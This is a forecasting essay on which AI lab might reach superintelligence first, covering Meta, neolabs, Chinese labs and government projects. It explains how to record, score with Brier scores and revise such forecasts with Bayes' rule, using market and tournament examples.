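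Even the July forecast supported only calling Meta underrated, not picking it to reach superintelligence first. Passing Google would have made Meta third. In the optimistic case, Kan and colleagues did not expect Meta to match Anthropic or OpenAI until the end of 2026, and in November its best model was 15 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. They had also praised Meta for taking "a true shot" at recursive self-improvement, but Zuckerberg now wants labs to devote most of their computing power to serving people. However, Wang said Meta had begun work on "larger and more scaled models", as Griffin (2026) reported in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*.

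Kan and colleagues named three events that would badly damage their case: Meta signing a long-term deal to sell computing power with no right to reclaim it, closing the group that builds training tasks, or letting its top researchers leave. All three are easy to watch for in 2027. It would also help to track the gap between Meta's best model and the leader's at each release, because Meta's rapid improvement is of little use if the leader is improving just as fast.

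### Neolabs that bet on another method

Someone who picks a neolab usually believes the leading labs' method is wrong, or at least inefficient. The table gives FutureSearch's forecasts of when six neolabs would first have a frontier model, roughly one in the world's top five. An unreleased model counts if reporting and independent experts credibly place it at that level. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

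| Neolab | Led by | Median date | Range | Forecast computing power, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 GW |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 GW |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.9 GW |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | 0.16 GW |
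| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 0.21 GW |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | 0.028 GW |

OpenAI's Stargate project is heading for about 10 gigawatts, roughly 11 times the highest of these forecasts. FutureSearch concluded that people who invest in neolabs "do not believe in recursive self-improvement". If the leading labs' advantage compounds, a startup has no time to catch up, so an investor in a neolab is betting that large language models will stop improving and leave time for another approach. FutureSearch noted that every prediction so far that they would stop improving had been "spectacularly wrong".

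The founders would probably give different answers. LeCun would accept half of the charge. He has said that nobody will build human-level AI on LLMs, and AMI Labs works on "world models", which learn how an environment behaves. He expects a plateau, and in his view a project that takes 13 years may still be the quickest one that works. But he is betting only against LLMs, not against superintelligence.

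Silver would have more reason to object, because a system that improves by practising is hard to describe as a bet against self-improvement. He calls human data a fossil fuel and wants systems that learn from their own experience, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it mastered board games by playing against itself. This approach is harder to apply to much of science and business, where there are no clear rules or winner as there are in a game. LLM developers also use reinforcement learning already, so Silver has to show that starting without human data works better than training on human data first and adding practice afterwards.

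Sutskever is betting on a small, focused lab. SSI has about 50 people and roughly $8 billion, and it does not have to use any of its computing power to serve customers. Its deal with Nvidia gives it early access to new chips, which the companies say will increase its computing power tenfold, and FutureSearch based its forecast of SSI's capacity largely on that deal. Sutskever could argue that recursive self-improvement needs a good idea and enough machines to run it, and that a small team can have both. But SSI must achieve self-improvement without the thousands of experiments a bigger lab can run, and nobody outside SSI knows whether it has the idea.

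FutureSearch's forecasts for SSI are more favorable than its conclusion suggests. FutureSearch gives SSI a 10% chance of having a frontier model by November 2027 and a 50% chance by April 2031. A straight line between those points gives about 34% by the end of 2029. If superintelligence arrived then, and SSI had the same chance as each of five other frontier labs once it had caught up, its overall chance of being first would be about 6%. An equal chance is generous for a lab that has only just reached the frontier, but it could be too low if SSI's idea were good enough to take it straight past the others, as its supporters hope.

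The claim about investors is also too strong because an investor can expect OpenAI or Anthropic to win and still put a little money into a rival. Nvidia invested $5 billion in SSI, which will use its chips, and Google funds Discovery Loop and provides its cloud computing. Nvidia and Google can profit even if neither neolab ever leads. A neolab can also be worth buying for its staff. In August 2026, Meta hired a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab (MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts*, 2026). This demand for staff makes the investment safer but the neolab less likely to be first, because its best people may finish the work elsewhere.

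Neolabs that release models are easy to check. Reflection AI's first open model, released in October, scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index when fifth place required 54. SSI doesn't plan to release a product, so a forecaster has to rely on leaks and expert opinion. For Ineffable, a useful sign would be a system that learns without human data and beats LLMs at a task less clearly defined than a game. AMI may not produce decisive evidence within a year.

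Several of these picks share the belief that the leading labs' progress will plateau and give neolabs time, and that belief is easier to test. If the leading labs' models keep improving at the present rate through 2027, the plateau has not come, and a forecaster should lower the neolabs' chances. A forecaster should not raise a neolab's chances just because it got through a year in which nothing could have proved it wrong.

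### A Chinese lab

A forecaster who picks a Chinese lab has to explain how it could overcome a shortage of computing power. American labs have about 16 times as much for training as Chinese labs, and China's chip factories depend on imported equipment that is subject to export controls. Kan and colleagues thought Chinese labs had too little computing power to truly reach the frontier.

The best answer is that Chinese labs may learn to build strong models with fewer chips. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. It has 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, but scored only one point below a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion, about 63 times as many. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called it "truly astonishing". If such gains carried over to the largest training runs, the chip shortage would matter much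 less.

High scores on familiar benchmarks may not carry over to new tasks. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that Chinese open models lost tens of percent of their scores when Artificial Analysis revised its index in October to include more secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. This suggests that their developers had become especially good at familiar kinds of test, though the new tasks may also favour expensive models. Even after the revision, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Gemini 4 Carbon on knowledge work.

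American labs are becoming more efficient too. Second Thoughts estimated that they cut the cost of a given level of ability about tenfold a year. To narrow the gap, a Chinese lab therefore has to improve faster than that and keep its methods secret. But Alibaba and DeepSeek publish many of their models, which lets American labs study them.

If the best Chinese lab is 6.5 months behind a single American leader and the gap typically changes by four months in a year, the simple model of a lead gives the Chinese lab about a 5% chance of being ahead after one year and 21% after four. Its chances are lower if several American labs are in front. Stealing the leader's model could raise its chances suddenly, although the lab would still need chips to run and improve the model. Looser export controls would also raise them, as would an American slowdown that China did not join.

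People who discuss China's chances often favor a particular policy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that export controls will only encourage China to build its own chip industry, and Nvidia would sell more chips if the controls were lifted. American labs can use fear of China to argue for lighter regulation. Their arguments could still be right, but a forecaster should look for evidence from people who don't benefit from a particular answer.

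The case for picking a Chinese lab would be much stronger if, by the end of 2027, a Chinese model reached the top five on tests its developer had never seen, or a Chinese lab secured enough chips to train at the scale of its American rivals. If neither happened, an early win for China would depend mostly on theft or an American slowdown.

### A government project

The LessWrong writer who ranked xAI first put an American government project fifth, but had no direct evidence for it, only speculation about researchers who had left their jobs for unknown opportunities. Since then, the government has mostly bought AI instead of building it. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts and its AI portal relied on commercial models. The British government has gone a little further by investing in Ineffable Intelligence through its Sovereign AI fund, but Silver still runs the company.

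A government that started from nothing would have to spend an enormous amount. Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and to bring 7 gigawatts into operation, according to an internal memo. A project on that scale would need chips, power lines and researchers, and outsiders would probably notice.

Taking over an existing lab is the more plausible route. The government would get the staff, models and computers at once, and would have a motive if it came to see superintelligence as a weapon. The Pentagon has already shown it is willing to pressure a lab. During the February dispute, officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it relaxed its limits on military use, according to RTVI. But they wanted to use Claude on their own terms, not to run Anthropic's research, and a takeover could drive away the people who make the lab valuable.

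The result would also depend on when the government took control. Under the model question proposed earlier, if officials seized a lab three months before it finished, the lab would still count as the winner. Metaculus's AGI forecast of 11% for a government project may therefore be too high for this version of the question, even if takeovers are fairly likely.

A large appropriation or a law giving officials control over training would make a government project much more credible. A year without either would be strong evidence against a project built from scratch. It would be weaker evidence against a takeover of an existing lab, because an emergency order could change who controls the lab within days.

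## Scoring and revising the forecasts

The tests proposed for SpaceX, Meta and the neolabs are useful only if someone can later check exactly what the forecaster predicted. Superintelligence may be years away, and people tend to remember their predictions as more accurate than they were.

### Keeping a record

A forecaster should write down the date, the definition of superintelligence, the rule for deciding who was first, a probability for every answer (including "nobody") and the reasons. The reasons matter because a forecast can score well by luck. Suppose two people each give Anthropic 40%, one because of its research automation and the other because they expect the government to shut OpenAI down. If Anthropic wins through automation, both get the same score, though only the first was right about why.

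The record also needs proxy questions that will resolve before the main one. The table lists five that would suit a forecast made in early December 2026. The ones about an AI research team and stolen weights are open predictions from *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) by the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field led by the investor Nathan Benaich.

| Proxy question | Settles | Why it matters for superintelligence |
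|---|---|---|
| Does Google still top Arena's text ranking? | December 31, 2026 | Whether Google can hold a lead |
| Has Grok 5 exceeded Claude Opus 5.5? | February 10, 2027 | Whether SpaceX can catch up |
| Has an autonomous AI team beaten human-led model research, with equal time and computing power? | Autumn 2027 | Whether research automation works without people |
| Has an AI-led cyberattack stolen the complete weights of a leading lab's closed model? | Autumn 2027 | Whether a lead can disappear through theft |
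| Does OpenAI have an AI researcher that can advance the field? | March 2028 | Whether OpenAI meets its own schedule |

Each question's exact wording belongs in the record too, because similar questions can have different results. In October 2026, Polymarket and Kalshi both ran markets on the best AI model, using Arena's text ranking. Google won on Polymarket, where traders bet on companies, but all three models listed on Kalshi, where traders bet on named models, lost, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). The two exchanges will also check the ranking two hours apart on December 31, so a change of leader between the checks could produce different results.

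### Scoring two settled proxies

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from the result. For a question with several possible answers, it is

Brier score = Σ (f*ᵢ* − o*ᵢ*)²

Here f*ᵢ* is the probability the forecaster gave to answer *i*, and o*ᵢ* is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who was certain of the right answer scores 0, and one who was certain of a wrong answer scores 2.

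Twelve people made forecasts in Metaculus' *On December 31st, 2024, which organization will have the most intelligent publicly* (2024). Members of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, were to judge which organisation had the most intelligent public model. The final forecast was 82.4% for OpenAI, 14.2% for Anthropic, 3% for Google and 0.1% for each of four other answers. The answer was OpenAI, so the score was 0.176² + 0.142² + 0.03² + 4 × 0.001², or about 0.05.

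Forecasters on Good Judgment Open did less well predicting the 2025 ARC Prize. They gave OpenAI 29%, "another organization" 28%, Google 17%, Anthropic and xAI 9% each, DeepSeek 6% and Meta 3%. The correct answer was "another organization". It adds 0.72², or 0.52, to their score, and the six wrong answers add 0.13, for a total of 0.65.

| Forecast | Chance given to the right answer | Brier score |
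|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, best public model at the end of 2024 | 82.4% | 0.05 |
| Good Judgment Open, 2025 ARC Prize | 28% | 0.65 |
| Equal shares for seven answers | 14.3% | 0.86 |
| Good Judgment Open's figures, with the 28% divided among the six named labs | 0% | 1.25 |

The Good Judgment forecasters' favourite lost, but they still scored better than an even split of the probability because they had given a large share to labs that the question did not name. Without that share, they would have scored much worse than an even split.

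The Brier score also rewards people for stating what they really believe. A forecaster who gives Lab A 35%, Lab B 25%, Lab C 20% and everyone else 20% can expect a score of 0.74 if those are the true chances. Claiming to be certain of Lab A would worsen the expected score to 1.30, because the claim would be wrong 65% of the time.

Scores for final forecasts can overstate a forecaster's skill, because forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches. Metaculus averages its scores over the whole time a question is open, on a scale where an even split scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. The crowd scored 60 on the 2024 question. A steady 82.4% for OpenAI would have scored 90, so the forecasters must have been much less sure earlier. A fair comparison between two people uses forecasts they made on the same day.

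### Why success on proxies proves little

Forecasters can score well on many proxies by assuming that nothing will change. Google won Polymarket's monthly question on the best AI model from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won from February to September, and Google won again in October. Someone who always named the previous month's winner would have been right in 12 of the 14 months from September 2025, without knowing anything about AI. They would have missed both changes of leader, and a superintelligence forecast depends on predicting such changes.

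A much larger test showed the same weakness. In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests) made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. After 38 of the 172 questions had settled, individual forecasters had failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

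The Institute also looked for a link between accuracy on these early questions and beliefs about threats to humanity by 2100, but the correlations were all close to zero. The early results therefore gave no reason to trust the optimists over the pessimists, or the reverse. The tournament had no question about which lab would reach superintelligence first, and its early questions may have been too few or too easy to reveal a link. Still, anyone who claims that a good record on monthly rankings carries over to forecasts about superintelligence needs to give a reason.

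Small samples make it harder to tell skill from luck. Suppose a forecaster can name the winner of a two-way contest 60% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance. It takes about 150 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At one question a month, collecting that many would take more than 12 years, and neighbouring months are not independent.

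The most useful proxies are events that would be a step towards superintelligence, such as a team of AIs doing better research than people. Forecasts of these events can be scored less often than forecasts of rankings and are harder to judge, but one such event can be better evidence of which lab will get there first than a year of Arena results.

### Musk's reversal

In September 2025, Musk wrote that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic", which, taken literally, is a probability of zero. In July 2026 he admitted that he had been "clearly wrong" and called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI", as Zimmermann reported. He argued that no company had released a model as good as Claude Mythos or Fable, and he expected Anthropic to have a second Mythos ready soon.

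The evidence was real but weaker than "obviously" implies. In June, Claude Fable 5 had led Epoch AI's index with 161 points to 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. ProPakistani (2026) reported that this was Anthropic's first lead there since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. About a week after Musk's post, Artificial Analysis scored OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol one point below Fable 5 on its own index, and Sol cost well under half as much per task.

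By then Musk also had a financial interest in Anthropic's success. He had called the company "misanthropic" as recently as February, but in May SpaceX rented it all of the Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and 220,000 Nvidia chips. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) explained that Grok had too few users to fill Colossus 1, that SpaceX wanted revenue before listing its shares in June, and that both companies saw OpenAI as their main enemy. Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* (2026).

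Musk's admission deserves some weight, because praising a rival did not help him promote Grok 4.5, which he had launched that same week. But it deserves less weight than it would if he had nothing to gain from Anthropic. Anthropic was a customer worth $15 billion a year to SpaceX, and SpaceX's shareholders would have been glad to hear that it was doing well.

A forecaster who picks Anthropic should note in the record that, under the contract, a competitor can withdraw Colossus 1 with three months' notice. Colossus 1 is equal to about a fifth of all the capacity Anthropic had in 2025. Musk had also claimed a right to reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", a clause that Fortune (2026) noted was missing from the press release. When someone later said he could "kill" Anthropic if he wanted to, Musk answered that he would never cut the company off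 in a way that hurt it badly.

Neither of Musk's statements can be given a Brier score. The first did not define winning or set a date, and the second was about who led in July. He retracted an estimate of zero without giving a new one.

### Grading FutureSearch's January pick

FutureSearch was more careful in its prediction. It used its January scorecard to pick Anthropic as the top lab "in AI, broadly construed, at the end of 2026", with Google and OpenAI perhaps tied for second. The author promised to check the result at the end of the year. The table lists the evidence up to early December.

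| Date in 2026 | Measure | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| February | Artificial Analysis's index | Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| February to September | Arena, at the end of each month | Anthropic |
| June | Epoch AI's index | Anthropic, by one point |
| Summer | Artificial Analysis's index | Anthropic 61, OpenAI 59 |
| September | Artificial Analysis's revised index | Anthropic and OpenAI, both 53 |
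| Late October | Artificial Analysis's index and Arena | Google |
| November | Artificial Analysis's index | Anthropic |
| November | Epoch AI's index | Anthropic and OpenAI, tied |
| November 24 | Arena | Google, with its three Gemini 4 models at or near the top |

The February result comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the summer scores from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and the September tie from a post by Artificial Analysis in the newsletter The Code.

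So far the pick looks right. Anthropic is first on one broad index and joint first on another. It trails on Arena, but Arena measures which answers users prefer, and FutureSearch was asking about the overall quality of a company's AI. The prediction of a close contest for second place also looks right. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra put OpenAI second on the index in November, while Google led on Arena. But FutureSearch did not name a ranking that would settle the question, so a critic who prefers Arena could call the pick wrong. A strong release in the last weeks of December could also change the answer.

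FutureSearch's reasons for its pick were nearly as accurate as the pick itself. It expected research automation to decide the race, and METR later found that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress considerably. FutureSearch also predicted that a shortage of computing power would not slow Anthropic down much, which was only partly true. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold. Amodei admitted to "difficulties with compute", and customers ran into usage limits. Anthropic resolved the shortage by renting machines, including some from xAI.

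FutureSearch's August article on neolabs included the claim "I called Anthropic's rise to the top lab of 2026 back in January". The prediction wasn't due to be scored for more than four months, and within three months Google was in first place. FutureSearch sells forecasts, so it has a reason to announce its successes early. The January article gave no probabilities, so the pick can't have a Brier score.

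### When the author is the judge

Traders on Manifold who bet in April 2025 on who would lead the AGI race at the end of that year had to trust the question author's subjective judgment. Manifold user Gen faced the same problem with *Will there be an AI language model that strongly surpasses ChatGPT*, a question on whether any rival's language model would "strongly surpass" OpenAI's by the end of 2025. It attracted 333 traders, and Gen issued 11 clarifications in the last five weeks.

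Gen decided that popularity would only break ties, which mattered because ChatGPT still had about 80% of the market. A year earlier, Gen had judged the models similar and chosen OpenAI for its popularity. Gen also said that a rival's lead would not count if OpenAI had something better in development and had just been slower to release it. GPT-5.2 came out in December and disappointed Gen. One trader pointed out that it ranked 14th on Arena's text list, below the model it replaced. Gen settled the question as "yes" on January 1, 2026.

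Gen's decision was reasonable, but traders who had bet months earlier could not have known what rules Gen would use. "It's vibes the whole way down", one of them wrote. Gen thought both Gemini and Claude were ahead of ChatGPT. If the judge of the AGI question agreed, Google or Anthropic would win. The April odds, which favoured OpenAI, would then score 0.84 or 0.90, about the same as the 0.89 for an even split among the nine answers.

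The State of AI Report (2026) also grades its own predictions, but under stricter rules. Each autumn it publishes about ten, and a year later it marks each one as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line reason. It doesn't edit the original wording or quietly change a verdict. Of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 that it has graded, 33 were hits (48%), 13 partials and 23 misses. Counting each partial as half a hit raises the success rate to 57%. The latest batch did worst on full hits, with 2 out of 10.

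Two of the predictions concerned which labs would lead. In 2021 the team predicted that within a year Anthropic would publish work on the level of GPT or AlphaGo and become a "third pole" of AGI research. In 2022 it scored this as a miss, commenting "Not yet". The team had identified a future leader well before most people, but its prediction was several years early. In 2025 it predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the Americans on a major leaderboard. It scored this as a hit because Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's web-development ranking in July 2026, though it conceded that this was only one task. Someone who took "overtakes the frontier" to mean the overall lead would have scored it as a miss.

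The team says its misses commonly came from bad timing, underestimating investors' enthusiasm, and choosing the right trend but the wrong company. The last mistake is a particular danger when predicting which lab will reach superintelligence first, because a forecaster can be right about how it will happen and still choose the wrong lab.

Like FutureSearch's January article, the predictions give no probabilities, so a 48% hit rate could mean the team did well on bold predictions or badly on safe ones. The team says it avoids safe predictions. Its rules call for a named event, a threshold and a deadline, but one of the nine predictions for 2027 reads, in full, "AGI 2027". People argued over whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI, so the team's grade for this prediction will probably be disputed too.

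### Revising by Bayes' rule

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities when news arrives. The forecaster multiplies each lab's probability by how likely the news would be if that lab were going to be first, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the new probabilities add up to 100%. The example starts from Metaculus's June 2026 figures for who will develop AGI first, and assumes news that is twice as likely if Anthropic will be first as if anyone else will.

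| Candidate | Before | Relative likelihood of the news | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 33.1% | 1 | 33.1 | 26.2% |
| Anthropic | 26.4% | 2 | 52.8 | 41.8% |
| OpenAI | 21.6% | 1 | 21.6 | 17.1% |
| Others | 18.9% | 1 | 18.9 | 15.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 126.4 | 100% |

Anthropic rises to about 42% and replaces Alphabet as the pick. Weaker news would also have changed the pick, because Anthropic overtakes Alphabet once the ratio exceeds about 1.25 (33.1/26.4).

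Choosing the ratio is difficult. For METR's report on Anthropic, a forecaster might think METR had a 60% chance of finding such a large speed-up if Anthropic is going to be first, and a 30% chance if Alphabet is, which gives the ratio of two. But if OpenAI is going to be first, the likely reason is that AI is speeding up research at all the leading labs, and METR might then have had a 45% chance of finding the same speed-up at Anthropic. Giving OpenAI a relative likelihood of 1.5 changes the forecast to 38% for Anthropic and 24% each for Alphabet and OpenAI.

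Forecasters can also easily count the same news twice. A new model, its benchmark score and an article about the score are mostly one piece of evidence. A forecaster who applied the factor of two once for the score and again for the article would put Anthropic at 59%.

### Too much revision and too little

Traders often react too strongly to one release. In late December 2025, a few weeks after Gemini 3 came out, Polymarket traders gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March and 65% at the end of June, according to The Deep View. Anthropic won both months. Even if traders had given Anthropic all the remaining probability, their forecasts would score 1.10 for March and 0.85 for June. The March score is worse than that of an even split among any number of labs, which is always below 1. FutureSearch picked Anthropic within weeks of those prices.

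Around the release of Grok 3 earlier that year, traders on Kalshi also raised Grok's chance of being the best model at the end of 2025 to 35%, ahead of both ChatGPT and Gemini, for about two weeks. In August, after OpenAI released GPT-5, a series of posts by Musk raised the price of Grok contracts by more than 500% within hours, but it then fell nearly all the way back. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025) describes a day trader, Foster McCoy, who noticed that others were misreading a ranking in GPT-5's favour. He bought Gemini contracts at around 40 cents and sold them at 87.

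A long winning streak can mislead traders too. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reports Kalshi's prices for the best AI at the end of the year as of August 14, 2026, when Anthropic had won six months in a row. Claude was at 66.2%, ChatGPT at 14.5% and Grok at 9.4%, which left about 10% for Google and everyone else combined. If Google still leads Arena on December 31, those prices will score about 1.28 at best.

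GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for a year, but no model since has led for much more than three months. A new leader should therefore change a five-year forecast only a little, unless its lead reflects a lasting advantage, such as a better method or a much larger supply of chips.

Some people make the opposite mistake and don't revise at all. Musk took ten months to retract his remark about Anthropic, although Claude had been winning on Arena since February. Forecasts in this field can quickly go badly out of date. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. Anyone still relying on those figures in the spring of 2025 would have ignored three years of evidence.

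The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the project had raised its estimate to 70–90%. Because it had published numbers in advance, the project could measure its error and revise its forecasts by a similar amount.

A forecaster can guard against both mistakes by deciding in advance how much each result will change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives SpaceX a 4% chance of reaching superintelligence first. The forecaster also thinks Grok 5 has a 50% chance of exceeding Claude Opus 5.5 by February 10, 2027 if SpaceX is going to be first, and a 20% chance otherwise. SpaceX's chance of being first then rises to 9.4% if Grok 5 meets the deadline and falls to 2.5% if it doesn't.

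The forecaster can also use these figures as a check. The overall chance of success is 0.04 × 50% + 0.96 × 20%, or 21%. Averaging 9.4% and 2.5% with weights of 21% and 79% gives 4% again. If the average were higher than 4%, the forecaster would be expecting to raise SpaceX's chances later, and should raise them now.
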